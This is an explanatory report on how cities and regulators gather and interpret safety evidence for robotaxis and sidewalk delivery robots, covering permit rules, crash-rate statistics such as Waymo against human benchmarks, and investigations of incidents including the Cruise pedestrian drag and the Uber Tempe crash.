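Other cities have banned or limited the robots. Toronto banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021. In early April 2026, Glendale's council voted to reinstate a moratorium while it worked out how to regulate them, according to Hoodline (2026). ABC7's *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* described the moratorium as drafted but not yet passed, so the two reports may cover different stages of the same process. In Chicago, an alderman put expansion on hold in one ward, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026).

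A pause gives a city time to write rules, but it produces no new evidence about robots on that city's streets. Glendale could use evidence from neighboring Los Angeles, where hundreds of robots already operate, if Los Angeles published its collision figures.

The table compares the six US cities' permit and reporting rules. "Not stated" means that the city's published rules or announcements give no figure.

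| City | Device limits | Fleet cap | Who permits | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 100 lb; 5 mph on sidewalks, 15 mph on roads | 75 per area, in three to six areas, unless LADOT allows more | LADOT, yearly | Collisions with traffic or property; theft, vandalism, hacking | Not stated | LADOT | Not for individual robots; the city may publish totals |
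| San Francisco | 3 mph, with a person within 30 feet | 3 per company, 9 in the city | Public Works, for tests only | Collisions, malfunctions, complaints, tampering, rule violations | Monthly | City Administrator and Public Works | Only a summary report to the supervisors |
| Auburn | Under 120 lb; 6 mph | None, but 50 feet between robots | No robot permit; business license and notice to the city engineer | Any injury, or $1,000 of damage | 24 hours | Police | No rule on publication |
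| Kirkland | Under 120 lb; 6 mph | Not stated; pilot limited to four small areas | Public works director, six months and then yearly | Number of accidents and equipment failures | End of pilot, then yearly | City | No rule on publication |
| Washington, D.C. | 90 lb without cargo; 10 mph | Not stated | DDOT | Any injury or property damage | Not stated | DDOT | Not stated |
| Chicago | Not stated; companies cite a 5 mph maximum | Not stated | Business department, with the transport department | Injuries | Not stated | City | Not stated; residents have petitioned for it |

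## What can the reported numbers show?

A crash report can help investigators find out what went wrong in one incident. Judging whether a fleet is dangerous requires both the number of incidents and the fleet's exposure, which is the miles, hours or trips over which they happened. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes its driverless miles in full. Its cars crash far less often on city streets than human drivers do, by its own count and an outside one. For sidewalk robots, there is too little public data to show even whether they hurt people less often per mile than cars do.

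### 927 crashes, in how many miles?

In the 12 months to June 2026, companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, according to the California State Assembly. Since 2021 they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, 183 of them minor and seven serious. Of all the crashes reported since 2021, 1,352 were in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas.

The state totals mostly show where robotaxis drive, and a total can rise while the crash rate falls. *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), counted 16 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in 2023 and 47 in 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. But the cars drove 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. With counts this small, even that fall could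 be due to chance, and the true rate could have dropped by 60 percent or risen by nearly a fifth.

The total also depends on the reporting rules, which NHTSA loosened in June 2025, so nobody can fairly compare the 927 crashes with an earlier year's figure. And one crash can produce several filings. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records and found 977 separate incidents. They then dropped about a quarter of those because the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road, or nothing had really crashed. (In one case a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.)

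Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, sorted 2,450 federally reported incidents by type and found that companies fill in the same form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise used to enter a remote operator. Searching the 2021 to 2024 reports for "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

Tow counts have a similar problem. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, and in 159 the other party's vehicle was. That is odd, because the automated vehicle is usually standing still when somebody hits it. Jang attributes the difference to companies sending a truck for any car that can't resume driving by itself, however small the dent. Tow counts therefore reflect a company's recovery routine as well as the severity of its crashes.

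### Waymo against human drivers

The newest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It is Waymo's own research, based on mileage that Waymo supplied, and covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers sorted Waymo's federally reported crashes into 11 types, such as a collision between vehicles at an intersection or a crash with a cyclist. They sorted human drivers' crashes from state police records the same way, for the same kinds of vehicles, roads and places, and divided each count by the miles driven.

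Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Its injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles. Robotaxis work late at night, and the study found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the overall average, depending on the place and the severity of the crash. People who drove where and when Waymo's cars do would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average driver.

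Teoh and colleagues provide the best outside check. They decided for themselves which crashes to count, and the insurers that fund IIHS have reason to want an accurate answer because they pay for the crashes. The check isn't fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind.

| Study | Miles | Crashes compared | Waymo's rate against humans' | 95% interval |
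|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Intersection crashes with an injury | 96% lower | 87 to 99% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Intersection crashes with an air bag deployment | 91% lower | 76 to 98% lower |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% lower | 77 to 88% lower |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78 to 100% lower |
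| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any crash a person would report to police | 68% lower | 60 to 75% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any injury | 81% lower | 68 to 89% lower |

The interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. In the IIHS study, it is narrow for all crashes combined and very wide for rarer kinds. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, 19 percent more per mile than human drivers, but the interval runs from 62 percent fewer to nearly four times as many. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, based on two crashes. More miles can settle such questions. By June 2026, after 271 million miles, Waymo had counted nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 its human benchmark predicted.

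Waymo has improved least on being hit from behind. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, compared with a predicted 169. In the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended each other, but the interval around that estimate just includes no difference.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of crash, and part from using different crash rates for human drivers. The human drivers in IIHS's comparison had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco area, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71, more than five times as high.

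IIHS's benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, because federal mileage figures come in that form. Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, where crashes are more common, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark is closer to what most people want to know, which is how a human would have done on the same streets, but it takes more modeling, and both adjustments make Waymo look better. Even against IIHS's much lower benchmark, Waymo had 76 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though that figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

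Unreported crashes skew comparisons with human drivers because a robotaxi company must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would not. About half of all crashes in the United States, and a third of those with injuries, never reach the police. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by 47 percent. Without this correction, the company's current figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be about 74 percent.

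Teoh and colleagues read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the vehicle. Only 22 percent of the crashes met that standard, including the doubtful ones. Some of these judgments were probably wrong, since the federal records mention police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers had ruled out. If the same share of Waymo's excluded driverless crashes belonged in the count, that would add about 49 crashes to the original 64, and Waymo's rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate.

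Another weakness of the narratives is that the companies write them. In 26 crashes that Jang checked, the coded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party. A language model that read the companies' accounts of the same crashes reached the same result in only seven. Human readers may do better, but IIHS also used the narratives to decide who hit whom, so its finding that Waymo's cars rarely hit the other party deserves more caution than its overall rate.

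About half the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had nobody inside, and an empty car has fewer people to injure. Jang looked at driverless-car crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an air bag. Somebody was hurt in 28 percent of them, and in 44 percent of those where the car had a passenger. The figure for human drivers was 66 percent, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. They don't explain the gap in crash rates, because air bags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and Waymo's rate of air bag crashes is also 82 percent below its benchmark.

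Some critics reject the comparison with the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues accept that a fleet can crash less often than humans and still be unsafe. A stricter benchmark, such as a sober and attentive driver, is hard to apply because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel. Insurance data allow a partial test. According to Waymo, a study of its insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than for people driving cars built from 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore account for very little of the difference.

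A more serious limit is that every study here leaves out freeways. A regulator therefore can't use Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes to judge how safely the company's cars drive in the freeway work zones that led California to restrict it in November 2026.

### Companies that don't publish their miles

None of this extends to other companies. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes in the IIHS data and Zoox had 10, but nobody outside the companies can turn those counts into rates without mileage data. Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require companies to report miles by month, location and type of operation. IIHS's president said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

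Because mileage data are missing, Jang's method compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. The share of crashes that involve a single vehicle is between a fifth and just over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path are also scarce among driverless cars. In rear-end crashes serious enough to count, the automated vehicle hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit. These results draw on every company that files reports, but they can't show whether a fleet crashes too often overall, because a fleet that had ten times as many crashes of every type as a safe one would have the same mix.

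Studies that take their mileage figure from a different source than their incidents can get rates badly wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided automated-vehicle incidents by 23.4 million miles driven in California and got 1.67 per million miles, which it called comparable to about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million for human drivers. It warned that its incidents included near misses and came from other states as well. The human benchmark can also count the wrong thing. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a robotaxi company's figure counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Waymo calculates that the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number as the benchmark understates the human rate by about 40%.

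### No deaths in 50 million miles

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving an automated vehicle in the federal data from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo drove 50 million driverless miles in that period.

If fatal crashes happen at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance is 5 percent when *rn* = ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

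For a fleet that has driven 50 million miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 6 per 100 million miles. The US road death rate was 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022 and has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo's record of no deaths therefore couldn't rule out a death rate more than four times the US average.

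IIHS's own data, which are more local, lead to the same conclusion. On the city streets it studied, 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would be involved in 1.1 fatal crashes on average over 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of being involved in none.

A fleet needs to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, or 273 million if the true national figure is now 1.1. Even a fleet twice as safe as the average would often fail this test. Its expected number of deaths in 224 million miles would be 1.5, and it would have only about a one-in-five chance of having none.

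Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, but the 3/*n* rule may no longer apply to it because two deaths have been reported to NHTSA. The California State Assembly's paper doesn't name the companies involved or say who was at fault. If both deaths were in crashes involving Waymo's cars, its death rate would be 0.7 per 100 million miles. The upper limit after two events is about 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 per 100 million, so the data would still be consistent with a death rate above the national average. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, and shows 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. It would be surprising if Waymo's death rate were as high as theirs, but for now its lower death rate is an inference from the injury data.

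### A clean year on the sidewalk

An imaginary delivery company has 100 robots that each travel 10 miles a day, or 365,000 miles a year in total. If nobody is hurt in the first year, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 divided by 0.365 million miles, or about 8 injuries per million miles.

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 1.5 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. The company could truthfully advertise a year without an injury even if its robots' underlying injury rate per mile were five times that of cars. To bring the upper limit on its injury rate down to the drivers' level, it would need about two million miles without an injury, or five and a half years at the same pace.

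Sidewalk injuries are likely to be milder, because the robots are light and slow. But Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, cites crash tests in which a 60-kilogram (132-pound) robot moving at 11 km/h (just under 7 mph) could severely injure people, especially children, who are more likely to be hit in the head or torso. Most companies now run lighter and slower robots, though some states allow that speed. The tests do not measure how often collisions happen.

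Miles may not be the best measure of exposure for a sidewalk robot. A robot that waits outside a restaurant for 40 minutes adds no miles, yet people have to walk around it and may trip over it. Hours on the sidewalk would include this waiting time, and the number of people the robot encounters would be a better measure still.

### What Chicago knows

More public information about sidewalk robots is available for Chicago than for most cities, but little of it came from the city government. *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a Chicago Tribune story reprinted by GovTech, reports that robots from Coco and Serve, the two companies in the city's pilot program, traveled nearly 30,000 miles there in 2025, and that the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents. Even if no one had been injured over 30,000 miles, the true injury rate could plausibly be as high as 100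 per million miles.

A 33-year-old man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but later processed a claim for him. Whether the city counts this as an injury depends on whose account goes on the form. Other entries in the city's records describe harm to the robots. A Coco robot had to be recovered from a canal in July 2025, and three Serve robots were "flipped" in December, two of them while standing still.

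Residents started collecting reports themselves. Josh Robertson began a petition asking the city to pause the program until it released safety and accessibility data. The petition, *Chicago sidewalks are for people*, says that by February 2026 more than 900 people had used its space for describing incidents. Some described collisions or blocked sidewalks, and a few mentioned robots getting in the way of emergency vehicles. Others said they were worried about surveillance. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*, Robertson said the reports included collisions with people, pets and cyclists.

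The city has since added a category for robots to 311, its non-emergency complaint line. Popular Science attributed this to how common such incidents had become. The transport department told WBEZ, the local public radio station, that two city offices also review monthly reports from Coco and Serve.

In March 2026, a Serve robot drove into the side of a bus shelter and shattered the glass. Two days later, a Coco robot did the same at another shelter. Nobody was reported hurt, according to OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents. The city said that both robots had made contact with the glass inside the shelter. Two companies' robots hit the same kind of surface within days, which suggests that transparent panels are a shared weakness, though neither company had published a cause. The public learned of both crashes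 quickly because there was video.

A runner's video is also the reason anyone knows that Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk at the end of August. Coco said the robots were moving again within minutes and that it had fixed the routing fault, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). A reporting system that counted only injuries and damage would have missed the incident.

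Some allegations take years to become public. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman in Tempe, Arizona, sued Starship in July 2026, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in the fall of 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at a university garage. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also reports on a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot hit him and who plans to sue. No court has ruled on either claim. Lawsuits are a poor way for a city to learn of injuries, since most people bruised by a robot will never hire a lawyer.

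### Nine hundred entries and a handful

The petition's 900 entries and the companies' handful of incidents could both be accurate, because they are counts of different things. Each count is also skewed in a predictable direction.

People who object to the robots are the most likely to find the petition and add an entry. Several of them may describe the same robot on the same corner, and nobody checks the entries against video. The number of people who met a robot without trouble is also unknown. So the 900 entries can't be used to calculate a rate, and they can't show whether things are getting worse, because the number grows whenever a TV station mentions the petition. They are still good evidence of what kinds of trouble occur. A blind pedestrian can report that a robot made them step off the curb, which the company's logs may not show.

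If only one entry in 50 described a real collision with a person, there would be 18 collisions, more than a handful. This proves nothing, because the companies' reports and the petition don't cover exactly the same months, but it is a good reason to compare the two lists.

The companies choose what to count and what to divide it by. After the shelter crash, Coco said it was the first time in more than a million miles that one of its robots had "collided with a structure like this". Coco counted miles from everywhere it delivers but only collisions with structures like a bus shelter, so the claim would hold even if its robots had hit a person, a dog or a parked bicycle. A person may also have been steering for much of that distance, so the mileage may be much less informative about Coco's software than about its business. CBS News Chicago reported that Serve's robots, unlike Coco's, already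 routinely ran autonomously.

### One form, and the miles

Chicago could fix much of this by having companies and residents fill in the same short form. It would ask for the time, the place, the company, the number painted on the robot, what the robot touched or blocked, whether anyone was hurt and, if so, whether they saw a doctor. The company would also report whether the software or a remote worker was in control, and keep the video. Each month it would report its robots' miles and hours on the sidewalk in each neighborhood.

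With two lists in the same format, the city could estimate how many incidents are on neither. Suppose the companies report 40 collisions in a year, residents report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The companies reported 12 of the residents' 30, or 40 percent. If they reported the same share of all collisions, there were about 100, and 42 of those are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking and releasing some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

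The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but they wouldn't be. A collision that brings an ambulance will probably be on both lists, while one that only brushes someone's ankle may be on neither, so the true total would tend to be higher than the estimate. Even so, a rough minimum of 100 is far more useful to a city council than a choice between 40 and 30.

Even with a better form, Chicago's robots would need about 67 years at 30,000 miles a year to cover the two million miles that would allow a fair comparison with cars. The program is growing, but cities would reach that total sooner by pooling their data. If the more than 500 robots that Serve runs in Los Angeles each covered 10 miles a day, they would pass two million miles in about 13 months. Pooling only works if both cities define a collision the same way.

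Even a good form would miss some harm. A wheelchair user who has stopped using a street because of the robots has no incident to report. To learn about people like that, a city would have to collect its own data. It could pay wheelchair users and blind pedestrians to travel the same routes before and after the robots arrive, and record how often they have to stop, wait or turn back. It could also put an observer on a few busy corners to count how many people each robot passes and how many have to step aside, which would provide a denominator for later complaint counts.

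## Who investigates when something goes wrong?

In the United States, several bodies may investigate the same robotaxi crash, each for its own purpose. When a sidewalk robot hurts somebody, the company that runs it may be the only investigator. In both cases, nearly all the evidence (camera footage, sensor logs and software decision records) is initially on the company's computers, so any outside investigation depends partly on the company's honesty.

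### What each investigator wants to know

| Investigator | Main question | Powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Does this vehicle or software have a safety defect? | Demand answers and records, fine companies, order a recall | A recall or a closed file |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | What caused this crash, and what would prevent another? | Subpoena evidence, examine the vehicle | A public report with recommendations that nobody has to follow |
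| State motor-vehicle agency | Should this company keep its permit? | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | An order to the company |
| Police and prosecutors | Did anyone break the law? | Search with a warrant, cite, arrest | A ticket, a charge or a closed file |
| The company | What did our system do, and how do we fix it? | Read everything the vehicle recorded | A software update, and whatever account the company gives |

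NHTSA's defect office opens a preliminary evaluation when complaints or crash reports suggest a defect, and sends the company a list of questions. If the answers don't settle the matter, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which its staff run tests, look for similar incidents, and try to work out what causes the fault and how many vehicles have it. The agency can then ask for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting, formally decide that a defect exists, and order the recall. The company can challenge the order in court.

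Cases seldom get that far, because companies usually file a recall first. Cruise filed one after complaints that its cars braked hard unnecessarily and other drivers ran into them. NHTSA closed that inquiry in August 2024, according to the California State Assembly. When NHTSA doubts that a recall has worked, it can open a recall query, as it did in November 2026 for 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behavior around school buses (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

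Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department freely. The NTSB invites organizations with technical knowledge, usually including the manufacturer, to help establish the facts as "parties". It bars their lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash because the company had been publishing its own account of the cause. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for a company to help the NTSB find the company's mistakes.

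A state motor-vehicle agency can act without finding the cause of a crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can decide that a fleet is unsafe and leave the company to explain the fault and prove that it has fixed it. Since April 2026 the DMV has also been able to act against a company that ignores its preliminary request for information.

### Four seconds of video

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco and fled. She fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Then it tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and traveled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before it stopped again.

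Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor side impact.

The next day Cruise's representatives met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol and showed them video from the car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't disclose that the car had moved again. If the car sped up and slowed down evenly, this second movement lasted about four seconds. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing.

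Later accounts differ on whether the DMV suspended or revoked Cruise's permit, and the California State Assembly's paper uses both terms. Both of the DMV's orders used "suspended" and allowed Cruise to resume once it had shown that it had corrected the deficiencies. The practical difference was small. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that there is "no set time for a suspension", and Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

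The DMV relied on a different rule for each permit. Under the deployment rules, it could suspend a company that had "misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. The DMV treated Cruise's failure to disclose as enough, though Cruise might have argued that a genuine but incomplete video misrepresents nothing. The testing rule, which California DMV (2023) applied in a companion order, fits the facts better because it covers any "act or omission" that makes testing an unreasonable risk. But the car had been running under the deployment permit, so the DMV had to reason that Cruise's test cars might respond to a pedestrian just as badly.

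Each order also cited the danger of the pullover itself as a separate ground, so the DMV could have suspended Cruise even if the company had played the whole video on October 3. Full disclosure might have brought the suspension forward by a couple of weeks, and Cruise's driverless cars were still on the road during that time.

These rules let the DMV punish the omission, but the omission came to light because two agencies talked to each other. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023) pointed out that the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission have overlapping jurisdiction over driverless cars. This overlap creates more paperwork for companies, but it also means they have to give several agencies the same account, and the agencies can compare what they were told.

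Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct and published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm found that before Cruise met with regulators on October 3, more than 100 employees knew that its car had dragged the pedestrian. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, but did not conclude that Cruise had intended to deceive them. According to the report, employees had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection interfered with playback in some meetings.

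Cruise was paying the firm, so the firm's finding about intent deserves some caution, though a whitewash would be unlikely to include the number of people who knew. A bad connection also doesn't explain why nobody in the room described the most serious thing the car had done.

| Body | What it acted on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Unsafe response to a pedestrian, and failure to disclose the drag | Both driverless permits suspended, October 2023 |
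| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Crash reports that left out the drag | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer supervision, September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 |

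Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company keeps to the terms. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company into which General Motors had put billions. The permit suspension did far more damage and came much sooner, 11 days after the DMV received the full video. The risk of losing its permit is probably a robotaxi company's strongest reason to be candid with regulators.

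California's rule on recorders covers the 30 seconds before a collision, but the decisive evidence in this crash came after the impact. Cruise's cameras captured it even though the rule didn't require that. A better rule would extend the minimum recording until the car has come to rest and the police or the fire department have finished with it.

### What the safety board found in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car.

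The NTSB published its findings in November 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

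A defect inquiry could have found all of this, but the NTSB also examined how Uber and Arizona came to allow such a car on the road with so little protection. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause. But it traced that inattention to Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and seldom checked the video of its drivers. Uber also had no safety plan for the testing program and no dedicated safety manager. The board criticized Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely.

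None of those failings was a vehicle defect, so a recall could not have fixed them. Uber could have corrected all its software and still had one bored employee watching a car that almost always drove itself.

The NTSB's weakness is that its recommendations aren't binding. It asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, but NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary. It asked Arizona to require applications and have experts review them, but Arizona's 2021 law relies on the company's own written statement instead.

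Prosecutors declined in 2019 to charge Uber with a crime. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Criminal investigators look for somebody who broke the law, but a robotaxi has no one in the driver's seat to charge.

### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries. The car had just dropped off a passenger and had nobody inside.

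Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed its required report on January 28, the last day allowed. That day, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, based on this one crash with a minor injury. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the time of day and the children nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It is also examining how Waymo's system is meant to drive around schools at drop-off and pickup, whether it keeps to the speed limit, and how the company responded after the impact.

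According to NHTSA's opening summary, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account published on March 3, draws on a school surveillance camera as well as the car's own video and differs somewhat. It describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front, and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban.

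A careful driver should expect that children are likely to be getting out of a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 a.m., whereas one double-parked SUV is an obstruction. Investigators in this case also had a camera that didn't belong to the company.

The car's speed is harder to judge. It was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph stretch of the school zone, but the impact was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph stretch. According to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, the car had probably been over the limit moments earlier.

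That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the published figures. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. This one had just turned left from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. It could have left the slower stretch at exactly 15 mph and gained the other 2 mph in that time with only gentle acceleration. Waymo's logs should show how fast it was going there, and both agencies can demand them.

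Waymo said in a blog post that its system had detected the child and slowed the car, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The company put the speed at contact below 6 mph and estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. The estimate comes from Waymo's own model and assumes the same approach speed, though a careful driver might have passed that queue at less than 17 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no speed at contact.

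After the collision, a Waymo remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. Clearing the lane was reasonable, since the girl had already walked away. But moving a car after it has hit a person is what went wrong in the Cruise crash, and it changes the scene before the police arrive. Companies should be able to show why they thought moving the car was safe.

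Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that both inquiries were still open in mid-2026. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December. The NTSB often takes more than a year to determine a probable cause, during which a robotaxi company may replace the software under investigation. The Santa Monica car was running Waymo's fifth-generation system.

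### Ten phone calls in Philadelphia

A pedestrian hit by a sidewalk robot has no equivalent of NHTSA to call. In the spring of 2026, a delivery robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind on a Philadelphia street corner. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*, 2026) that it came at her once or twice more after she kicked it. She was left with a scratch and wanted someone to know what had happened.

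It took her about ten phone calls and half a day. Uber, which had arranged the delivery, didn't seem to know that its robots were in Philadelphia. Avride, which made the robot, offered to tell its insurer, though she wasn't making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the city parking authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not the robots. A dispatcher on the city's 311 line suggested filing a police report. When the newspaper asked the federal agencies, the Consumer Product Safety Commission pointed to NHTSA, and NHTSA pointed to state and local authorities.

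Pennsylvania requires companies to report incidents to the state transport department, PennDOT, within 24 hours. Avride reported her incident within that time, and it was the first such report in the state. PennDOT can suspend or revoke a company's authorization. Avride said that its robot had been finishing a turn, and that the company had taken measures to make a repeat less likely. Neither PennDOT nor Avride published a finding on why the robot kept coming.

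A more serious injury doesn't necessarily lead to a better investigation. Trudy Perez, the Tempe parking attendant who sued Starship, was 73 when she was injured, according to Fox 10 Phoenix. The campus police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), describes two security-camera recordings from September 22, 2023. In them, Perez waits for the robot to pass and starts to cross behind it. The robot abruptly reverses and knocks her onto her back, then drives forward a few feet and reverses toward her again while she lies on the ground.

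Van Buhler, the responding officer, saw nothing in front of the robot that would explain why it had backed into her. He labeled the report "No Crime", and the police closed the case 78 minutes after the call came in. That was reasonable, because the police's job is to look for offenses and there was no sign of one.

A Starship representative told Van Buhler that footage from the robot would take about 24 hours. The representative also asked for the police's own recordings and for Perez's details, to offer insurance information and "promo codes". Van Buhler wrote that he would add a supplement to his report when the footage came. The copy that the police released in July 2026 contains no such supplement.

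The lawsuit may bring out the robot's logs nearly three years later, if Starship has kept them. Perez's lawyers allege that the sensors and software were defective and that the company used the campus as a testing ground. A civil court can make a company hand over evidence, but only after somebody sues, and the parties can settle without telling the public what they learned. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) reports that Conor Shannon, the New Jersey cyclist with a similar claim, broke his shoulder and injured his head.

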